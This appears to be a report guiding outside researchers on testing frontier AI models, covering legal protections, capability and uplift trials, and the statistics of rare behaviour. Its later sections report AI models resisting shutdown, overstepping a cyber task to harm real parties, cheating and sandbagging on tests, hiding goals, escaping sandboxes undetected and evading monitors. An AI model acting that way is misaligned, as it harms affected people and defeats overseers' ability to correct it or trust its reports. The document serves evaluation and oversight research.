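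The EU's whistleblower directive, which the AI Act applies to reports of breaches of the Act, is broader. It covers contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff, among others, if they learned of the breach in a "work-related context". A university scientist might argue that testing models is their work, but it would be unwise to rely on this before a court has accepted it. The definition also requires that the person could suffer retaliation within that work, and a developer cannot dismiss someone else's employee.

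Different rules apply if an employee sends outside scientists internal documents. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call. The call concerned a matter of public importance, and the host had played no part in recording it. Scientists who receive documents without asking for them have a stronger claim to this protection than those who encourage an employee to take them or who supply a password.

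Leaked documents may also contain trade secrets. Even scientists who have signed no confidentiality agreement can be liable under US law for disclosing a secret if they knew that it came from someone with a duty to protect it. Federal law makes an exception for anyone, not only employees, who reveals a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The exception does not cover publication or a report to a foreign regulator. A model's danger is not by itself a violation, so a scientist relying on the exception should identify the law that the developer may have broken, such as SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

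The EU's trade-secrets directive has an exception for people, including outsiders, who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the public interest. National courts decide how far the exception extends.

The group may also have to protect the person who sent the documents. In 1998 a federal appeals court refused to make two academics give Microsoft their confidential interviews with employees of Netscape, its competitor. The judges treated the academics much like journalists, but they weighed Microsoft's need for the material against the harm of disclosure. Another court could weigh them differently and reach a different result, so scientists should not promise a source absolute secrecy.

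### Whether a safe harbour would shelter attackers

The main objection to a safe harbour is that criminals could use it too. A person who wants help with a weapon can claim to be a researcher, and the developer sees the same questions either way. If the developer has to tolerate those questions, it may lose one of its best ways of stopping misuse.

Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on how testers behaved. A tester would have to report flaws promptly, leave other users' data alone, and keep dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who broke these rules or the law would lose protection when a court or reviewer later examined their conduct. Judging conduct afterwards works well for the legal half of the proposal, because a developer can promise not to sue genuine researchers without switching off any filter.

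Reviewing accounts after the fact is less reassuring for the technical half, since an attacker may already have the answer by then. Registering researchers beforehand deals with this better. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers, issue them traceable API keys, and take responsibility for any misuse. But they warn that developers might choose only a few partners and exclude their critics. Developers would also learn who is testing their models, which some researchers may want to avoid.

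A determined attacker will ignore terms of service that a cautious university will obey, so strict rules without an exception for research can deter more testing than misuse. This is a better argument for protecting researchers than the claim by Klyman and colleagues that safety testing entails no additional risk because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, since a published method can help people who would not have found it on their own. A reasonable compromise would be to protect everyone who follows the rules from lawsuits, but to require registration before relaxing account enforcement for the most dangerous subjects.

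### Checks to make before testing

Few of these protections clearly cover a group with an ordinary account, so it should prepare before it sends the first question.

1. Save dated copies of the terms of service, the usage policy and any safe harbour. Look for rules on automated queries, attempts to bypass safeguards, and publication, since some disclosure programmes restrict what researchers can make public.
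2. Check that any safe harbour covers this model and this kind of research, and find out who judges good faith. If the answer is unclear, ask the developer in writing, unless warning it would spoil the test.
3. Choose the least risky test that could support the claim. Harmless stand-ins and plain questions are less likely to break a rule than attempts to defeat a filter.
4. Ask a lawyer about the laws of every country involved, including those on illegal content. Get approval from the university's ethics board.
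5. Find out in writing whether the university will pay for a legal defence, and arrange any insurance before publishing.
6. Use an account in the group's real name that no other project depends on. If the developer suspends it or sends a cease-and-desist letter, stop and get legal advice before trying again.
7. Keep complete records, and write every email on the assumption that the developer's lawyers may one day read it. Record who funded the work, and store the identities of confidential sources separately. After receiving a subpoena or a threat of legal action, do not delete anything without a lawyer's advice.

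## Testing what a model can do

A capability test gives a model harmless tasks that need some of the same skills as a harmful task, and compares its results with people's. The university group can run one through its paid account. It has to identify which model it is testing, decide how to score the answers before it sees any, find people to compare the model with, and repeat the test. A second group then has to be able to get the same result.

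### Recording which model answered

The group should request a dated version of the model, which many APIs offer, because a product name is not enough to identify a model. It should also save every input and output in full, along with the version the API reports, the settings and the tools the model could use.

Even a complete log contains only what the service reports about itself. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers companies that sell access to one model and, deliberately or by accident, serve another, such as a smaller model from the same family. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a check for such substitutions that looks for responses the named model would have been unlikely to write. On 26 honest services offering two downloadable models, its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a service sent 10% of requests to a substitute, the check had at least a 69% chance of detecting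 it in 13 of the 16 combinations tested.

A tester needs a copy of the named model to calculate how likely it is to give a particular response, and outsiders do not have copies of closed models. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) points out that outsiders usually see only a fixed interface, and that checks based on style or behaviour alone are often unreliable. A cruder precaution is to send the same fifty harmless questions on each day of testing. A sudden change in the answers suggests the service has changed. Steady answers do not prove the service is running the named model, so the alert should say that the group tested "the service sold as Model M, version 3.1".

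If the model is downloadable, the group can run the weights itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this with a Chinese model for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It then reproduced the developer's published scores on two public tests to check that it had set the model up correctly. CAISI warned that tests through an API might give different results, especially for safeguards.

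### Tasks and scoring rules

The Virology Capabilities Test is a well-known set of stand-in tasks, with 279 questions that cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leave out explicitly hazardous material. In the version evaluators use most, each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Random guessing succeeds about 6% of the time with four statements and 0.1% with ten.

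New or private questions test a model more reliably than published ones, which it may have seen in training. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored well below the older Opus 4.6.

The group should fix its scoring rule in advance, or it may drift towards whichever rule makes the model look most alarming. It can file a plan with a public registry that records the date. The plan should state the number of questions and attempts, what counts as correct, and which result would count against the claim. Graders should not know whether a person or a model wrote an answer.

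*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a good example of preregistration. The researchers registered their laboratory trial before it began, and their analysis plan before they knew which participants had used AI. They lowered one threshold for success after the laboratory work ended, but they still did not know who had used AI, and they reported the change.

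It is best for the group to report two scores, one that counts refusals as failures and one that leaves them out. The first measures what a customer gets. The second comes closer to measuring what the model knows, although it may be too high if the model refused the hardest questions.

### Experts as a yardstick

Experts scored 22.2% on the virology test, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. A score of 44% would therefore be about twice the expert score, even though it would fail most university exams. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use anything except AI models and colleagues. They might have done better with more time.

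The experts and the model have to answer the same questions. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports results for only the 107 questions that do not need images, so it compares them with the experts' score on those questions, 21.1%, and does not extend them to the full test.

Experts show how hard the questions are, but only a comparison with less skilled people can show uplift.

### Why failures are harder to interpret

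In July 2026 CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

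Despite the nine failures, the one success shows that the model can do at least this much. However, the simulated network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so any claim about better-protected networks is an inference.

Suppose all ten attempts had failed. A model that succeeds 10% of the time will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. So a group could easily test a model with Kimi K3's abilities and wrongly report that it can't do the task.

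Safeguards can make a capable model score zero on a test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra before release, with access that no ordinary customer has. In one test, the model had to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), versions with the public safeguards refused every request, which is all a customer would have seen, while a version without biological safeguards scored 69.8%.

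Weak elicitation, meaning too little effort to get a model's best performance, has the same effect on a smaller scale. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. A model may also run out of computation, hit a rate limit, or hold back because it detects that it is being tested. When a model fails a test, the group should therefore say only that it did not find the ability, and give the number of attempts, the prompts and the budget.

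Successes can mislead too if the model has memorised the answers or found a shortcut in the wording. SecureBio checked for shortcuts with a revised virology test that makes them harder to use. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both versions, so shortcuts probably do not explain its result.

### From a high score to uplift

Two trials compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet, and reached very different results.

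| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 novices | 153 novices |
| Groups | 10 people alternated between using models and not; 47 did one or the other | Random assignment: 77 with models, 76 without |
| Tasks | Eight sets of biology problems on a computer | Five laboratory tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
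| Main result without models | About 5% accuracy | 6.6% completed the three core tasks |
| Main result with models | Just over 17% accuracy | 5.2% completed them |

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate than those without, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is closer to three and a half times. On the virology test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them, above the experts' 22.2%.

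Even on a computer, the novices failed to use much of what the models could do. In a molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using models scored 25.3% and experts scored 32.5%. Using models did not help novices on another task. Everyone in that task received the main research paper on the problem, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper gave them the help that models would otherwise have provided.

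In the laboratory, four of the 77 people with models finished the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The models may still have helped. People who used them got further at 21 of 22 stages, and 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, though that difference just missed statistical significance. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated the average benefit at about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

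The trial was also less sensitive than its designers had planned. They had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. Earlier laboratory trials were far smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight participants and one with ten.

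The tasks explain more of the gap between the two trials than the models do, since both trials used the leading models of mid-2025. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. In the laboratory trial, models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, which a novice would struggle to spot, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

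The choice of outcome probably mattered too. Suppose a task has three steps, and a model raises the chance of success at each step from 35% to 45%. The chance of completing all three rises from about 4% to 9%, an increase that a trial with 75 people per group would probably miss. The university group should pilot its tasks and pick ones that a sizable share of people can finish without AI.

Neither trial can show that a current model is safe. The models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may need less skill from the user. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) found that an OpenAI model could write instructions for a laboratory robot, which then assembled DNA correctly, doing work that novices would otherwise have had to do by hand.

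Uplift does not measure risk directly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it suggests that scientists writing an alert should not assume that five times the uplift means five times the danger.

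### Government tests that outsiders can repeat

Downloadable models are the easiest for a second group to check, because everyone can run the same weights. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI gave models 70 short cybersecurity tasks, with five attempts at each, and ten runs on a simulated company network. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, a downloadable model, matched the best closed models released four months before it. On the network, it only got as far as a model almost seven months older.

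UK AISI gives the network result less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't keep a long plan going. CAISI, using different tests, also found that GLM-5.2's cyber abilities were similar to those of a model four months older. Similar results from two institutes using different tests are better evidence than one institute repeating its own test.

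Exact scores are harder to reproduce. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 21.4%, with a standard error of 0.9 points. The joint report on Kimi K3, published two weeks later, lists GLM-5.2 at 24%. CAISI also says its scores on one popular software test tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of different prompts, tools and computing budgets. A second group should expect to find the same pattern, and the first should say in advance how large a difference in scores would worry it.

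To repeat a test on a closed model, the second group needs its own account, the exact model version and settings, and the original code and questions. If the code or questions are sensitive, the group may have to receive them privately. It should grade the answers before it sees the original results. Outsiders cannot repeat every test in the government reports, because the institutes tested the American models with some safeguards switched off.

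### A worked comparison

Suppose Model M answers 44 of 100 virology questions correctly and experts answer 22 of 100. The difference is 22 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would vary from one sample of questions to another, is

√(0.44 × 0.56 / 100 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 100) ≈ 0.065, or 6.5 points.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 13 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 9 to 35 points. The interval is well above zero, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The group can say that the model outscored these experts on questions of this kind, probably by 9 to 35 points. It should not say that the model is twice as good as an expert, because the interval for the ratio of the scores runs from about 1.3 to 3.1.

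The formula treats the 200 answers as independent, but they rarely are. If the model and the experts answer the same questions, the group should compare them question by question. If both are right on 15 questions, only the model on 29, and only the experts on 7, the interval narrows to about 11 to 33 points.

Related questions widen the interval. If the 100 questions come in sets of five about the same experiment, with a correlation of 0.3 between answers in a set, the interval becomes about 3 to 41. Asking the model each question ten times shows how much its answers vary, but adds no information about questions that are not on the test. The group would need about 640 questions for each side, with independent answers, to reduce the margin to 5 points.

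A confidence interval doesn't correct for leaked questions, poor grading or a test that has little to do with the harm. This comparison also included no novices, so it did not directly measure uplift. It is still a good reason to run a controlled trial, or for a regulator to ask the developer whether it has run one.

### Cost, speed limits and short windows

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026). Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR estimates that the virology test cost $0.4 million to create, and another biology benchmark $2.9 million. METR considers the need for skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, and suggests running large trials about every six months to check whether cheaper tests still predict what people can do.

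In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some contracted evaluators had only days with a model before release, down from weeks. Several testers often shared one connection with a usage cap. Harder tests can also be expensive. One evaluator said that a realistic cybersecurity test would require secret software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

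SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. It got updated versions on 6 November and submitted its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. SecureBio therefore had 15 business days, compared with the 20 that the EU's Code of Practice calls for in most cases.

The university group has no release date to meet and can afford a modest test. UK AISI estimates that one run on the simulated network costs about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 for GLM-5.2, so ten runs would cost about $850 or $460. Expert answers to 100 questions would take up to 50 hours of paid time. Usage caps are harder to plan for. If the cap is 200 questions a day, asking the fifty reference questions daily leaves 150 for the test, so ten rounds of 100 questions would take seven days. If the answers to the reference questions change on the third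 day, the group will have to start again.

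## Testing how a model behaves

A behavioural test measures a model's propensity, which is how often it does something without being asked. Outside scientists may look for deception, harmful actions the model wasn't told to take, or a hidden aim, which is a goal it acquired in training and conceals.

Some of this behaviour is common enough to appear in a small test. In July 2026 UK AISI told Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the task in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. That rate of 21% is imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%, but it is enough to show that something went wrong.

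Rarer behaviour is much harder to study. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) built office scenarios for UK AISI in which models could do things people would disapprove of, such as suppressing a message or dismissing a security alert. In the first versions, the models typically did none of these things.

### How many trials a rare behaviour needs

If a behaviour occurs at a rate p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent trials is

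1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Suppose a model deceives its user once in every 10,000 conversations. In 3,000 trials, the university group would have only a 26% chance of seeing this at least once. To have a 95% chance, it would need about 30,000 trials. As a rule of thumb, the number of trials needed for a 95% chance is about three divided by the rate of the behavior.

The same rule applies when the tests find nothing. If the group sees no deception in 3,000 trials, it can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 3,000, or 1 in 1,000, but it can't say that the rate is zero. If people use the model a billion times a day, a rate just under 1 in 1,000 would still mean almost a million deceptions daily.

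| True rate | Trials for a 95% chance of one sighting | Expected cases in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Outsiders will struggle to get past the second row. With a cap of 200 questions a day, 30,000 trials would take 150 days. If each trial were a run on UK AISI's simulated company network, which costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, the 30,000 trials would cost about $2.55 million.

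Observing the behaviour once proves that it can happen, but gives little information about how often it does. If the group saw one deception in 3,000 trials, the 95% interval for the rate would run from about 1 in 120,000 to 1 in 540. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) warns against confusing the discovery of a failure with an estimate of its probability.

### Choosing and grading the trials

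The formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations the claim is about. Suppose the group writes 30 scenarios and runs each one 100 times, for a total of 3,000 trials. If only one situation in 1,000 provokes the behaviour, there is a 97% chance that none of the 30 scenarios does, however many times each is run. Repetition still matters because harmful answers to a given question can be rare. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found questions for which harmful outputs appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

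Real conversations are a good source of scenarios. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took anonymised conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, kept the beginning of each, and had a new model write the next reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that in tests with GPT-5 models, the method correctly predicted trends in errors 92% of the time. Williams and colleagues found that public collections of chats also gave informative results, so outsiders can use the method without OpenAI's private logs.

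This method becomes less precise as behaviour gets rarer, as *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out. The paper estimates the probability of rare, severe behaviour using only black-box access, and tests this approach on ten downloadable models and two frontier ones. But it studied excessive use of computing resources, which is much easier to measure than deception.

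With thousands of transcripts to grade, the group will probably use another AI model, which will make mistakes. If 30,000 transcripts contain three real deceptions and the grader wrongly flags one harmless transcript in 1,000, it will produce about 30 false flags alongside the three real ones. People should read every flagged transcript before the group reports a deception rate.

Graders also miss cases, so UK AISI treated the cheating rates its automated monitor found in its tests as lower bounds. Asking the models could not replace monitoring, because they did not consistently admit to cheating and called their behaviour wrong in fewer than half of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

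### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. A model with this ability may behave better during a test, much as Volkswagen's software cut emissions when it detected an official inspection.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3 model. When researchers removed passages in which o3 reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a second comparison, they inserted such passages, and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness always affects black-box results.

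Apollo tests models for developers and was arguing for more access. The wider evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which saying they were in a test had little effect on how reasoning models behaved.

Outsiders can tell a closed model that it is in a test and see what changes, even though they cannot edit its reasoning. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that tempted models to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when a line at the top said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated in almost none of the other environments built to catch cheating, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws.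 The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

Evaluation awareness weakens the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a fail. Suppose that half of all comparable models have a harmful tendency, and that a test flags 90% of those models and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. A model that passes has about a 10% chance of having the tendency, and a model that fails has about a 95% chance. If 60% of the harmful models recognise the test and behave well, a model that passes has about a 40% chance of having the tendency, not much better than the initial 50%, while a model that fails still has about an 88% chance.

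The group can't rule out that a model knew it was being tested just by searching transcripts for remarks about tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test unprompted only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

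A developer can look inside a model for signs that it is aware of being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made. But the system card gives little or no estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour, so outside scientists could use an alert to ask the regulator to find out.

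Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was problems that would take about six minutes.

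An outsider could easily overstate another result from the same study. In the weakest of several simulated sandboxes, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without alerting a monitor in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure excludes runs in which the model refused to try, which were 64% of its runs overall. If refusals were equally common in the weakest sandbox, the model escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there. The researchers had also told it to try, so the result measures its ability to escape, not how likely it is to try unprompted.

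Awareness can make a bad result harder to interpret as well, since a model that thinks a scenario is a game may do things it would not do elsewhere. After the July incident, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues ran simulated replicas of the test for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but its reasons were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes that real people are simulated can hurt them whatever its motives.

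Newer models behaved better, but UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or the models' awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Both organizations had far better access than the university group will have.

### Searching for a hidden objective

A model's hidden aim may not show in any single answer, and testers may not know what to look for. Researchers study this problem with auditing games, in which one team plants an aim in a model and other teams try to find it.

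In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automated graders used in its training, even where the graders were wrong, and to hide this. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its aim. The three that found it could inspect the model's weights and training data. The team that failed could only query the model through an API, much like the university group. With one model and four teams, the experiment can't show whether the weights or the training data made the difference.

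The game also had no harmless models, so no team could raise a false alarm. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included some. Sandbagging means concealing an ability by doing badly on a test. Of the five models in the main game, two were sandbagging and three were harmless but had odd habits, such as switching languages. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had identified one sandbagger, missed the other, and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbagging.

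The auditors could examine the models' internals, but Taylor and colleagues blame the failure on the auditors relying too much on prompting and reading transcripts. When the auditors could also train the models further, they got two of the five right, which is still worse than guessing. The other team had built these models to fool the auditors, and there were too few models to give a dependable error rate. Even so, the three false accusations are a warning to outsiders, who will also see plenty of strange but harmless behaviour.

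*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version with 56 models and an AI agent as the investigator. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and had been trained not to confess it. The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of its attempts using ordinary chat. The best black-box tool, which used a second AI model to generate many varied inputs, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that inspected the models' internals did worse than the best black-box tool.

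This is more encouraging for outsiders than the 2025 game, but less so than it looks. The agent succeeded if any of up to ten guesses was right, but a regulator would not take an alert with ten guesses seriously. The best tools also need more control over the input format than many commercial services allow. On the hardest models to audit, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

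Ordinary chat worked well for detecting habits that appear in many conversations, such as flattery. It rarely caught a model that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. Confessions were also unreliable, because when Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted models' internals to make them more honest, the models often admitted to faults they did not have.

### The dispute over shutdown resistance

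In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism. The models were working through a series of maths problems when a message told them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently interfered with the shutdown so that it could finish, sometimes even after an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro also interfered, though less often.

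This could mean the models had something like a survival drive. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, suspected a simpler cause and rebuilt the experiment. The team's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports how often Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 1,000 runs of each version.

| What happened in the test | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
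| The shutdown message came without advance warning | 7% |
| Instructions said that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it | 84% |
| Instructions also said that the shutdown took priority over everything else | 100% |
| Instructions also said that a newer model would replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown came only after the model had finished its problems | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, across 500 runs of each. When Gemini failed to comply despite the warning, its reasoning cited a need to finish the task or at least save its work. In 89% of those cases, the reasoning also included doubt about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. The team concluded that ambiguous instructions had caused the resistance and that the experiment provided little evidence of a self-preservation drive.

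The 7% figure is not comparable with Palisade's results because Google DeepMind counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to save work, while Palisade counted only successful sabotage.

Palisade Research had also tried clearer instructions, but got a different result. Its strongest version told models that allowing the shutdown "should take priority over literally any other instruction". Palisade's *Shutdown resistance* reports that clearer wording reduced the resistance, but that OpenAI's reasoning models often still disabled the shutdown script. Google DeepMind then tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the experiment and found it less effective than DeepMind's wording. A few words made a large difference, which is a good reason not to infer a model's motive from any one version of the experiment.

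Google DeepMind's clearer instructions both gave the shutdown priority and told the model to keep requesting problems, because it had sometimes treated stopping all action as the way to accept a shutdown. Some of the 16% of runs that failed to comply after the warning therefore probably reflected confusion rather than resistance. Even the perfect scores, with no failures in 1,000 runs, are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and the team accepted that more runs might produce some resistance.

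A critic argued in the comments that a model that obeys a clear order may still have worked out that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal. As models improve, they may apply the same reasoning in situations that no instruction covers. One of the investigators replied that the results did not rule out a general tendency toward self-preservation, but that this experiment was no longer evidence for one.

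Palisade's observation is better supported than the explanation that the models were trying to survive. Some models disabled a shutdown mechanism after being told to allow the shutdown, and Google DeepMind agreed that this was a legitimate concern. It considered the danger an accident caused by unclear instructions, not a model pursuing its own agenda. If the university group finds something similar, it should report what the model did, how often and under which instructions, without claiming a motive.

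### Controls for a behavioural test

The most useful control is to change one feature of the scenario at a time. The group could run the same task with conflicting instructions, with a clear order of priority between the instructions, and with no conflict. This can take few runs when the behaviour is common. If the change had no effect, a gap as large as eight failures in 50 runs of one version and none in 50 runs of another would occur only about 0.6% of the time.

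Even a clear difference may have an innocent explanation. In one of the office scenarios, a user asked an assistant to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models practically never disobeyed unless their goals conflicted with the user's. But when Järviniemi and colleagues read the transcripts, they found that the models were often asking the user for clarification before going ahead.

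The group should also vary the wording, but it should not treat the most alarming version's result as typical. Suppose it writes 20 versions of a scenario in which someone threatens to replace the model, and the true rate of misbehaviour is 5% in all of them. With 20 runs of each, there is a 79% chance that at least one version will show a rate of 15% or more. If the group picks that version, removes the threat and reruns it, the rate will probably fall back towards 5%, making it look as if the threat caused the misbehaviour when it had no effect.

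Järviniemi and colleagues faced the same problem, because they had to adjust their scenarios to produce any misbehaviour. They registered their research questions in advance and tested each adjustment on randomly chosen models and conditions. They then collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 scenarios. Giving a model a goal, or a conflict with people's goals, increased misbehaviour in 92% of the cases where it had a large effect. A quirk of one scenario is unlikely to explain such a consistent result, but the researchers do not know how well their results carry over to ordinary use.

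A realistic setting makes a test harder for the model to detect. Outside scientists can take tasks from public conversations, include the irrelevant emails and files that a real office would have, and avoid plots that point to one dramatic choice. They can then run some trials with an added line stating that the scenario is a test. If misbehaviour drops sharply in those trials, finding no misbehaviour in any scenario that looks like a test deserves little weight.

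Finally, the group should publish its full instructions and its transcripts, including those from runs in which nothing happened, and remove only details that could help someone cause harm. Palisade's published transcripts let Google DeepMind rebuild the experiment before Palisade had released its code. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited* describes a later one-week project in which a participant in a BlueDot training programme set out to repeat the experiment.

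## Reading published and leaked documents

The university group can also build an alert by comparing what a developer promised with what it later published, which doesn't require querying the model. SB 53 makes some of those promises legally binding. A regulator can check this evidence quickly, and the developer can hardly deny having written the words, though it can still dispute what they mean.

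### From a promise to a gap

The group first has to find out which of the developer's promises are legally binding. According to Fortune (2026), SB 53's framework rules cover companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more. One company may also have several safety documents with different legal status. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that Anthropic published a short Frontier Compliance Framework just before SB 53 took effect and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. An alert that accused Anthropic of breaking SB 53 by departing from the Responsible Scaling Policy could fail simply because that policy is voluntary.

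The group then copies each promise, word for word, into its own row of a table, beside the passage in the system card that should meet it. METR (2025) released a template framework into the public domain, and its headings, such as post-market monitoring and independent external assessors, show what a thorough framework covers. But leaving out one of these topics is a breach only if the law requires a developer's framework to cover it.

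Promises with numbers are the easiest to check. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying models that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, an honesty test. A week later, according to Gallagher, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding, so even with a clear number, there was room to dispute which models it covered.

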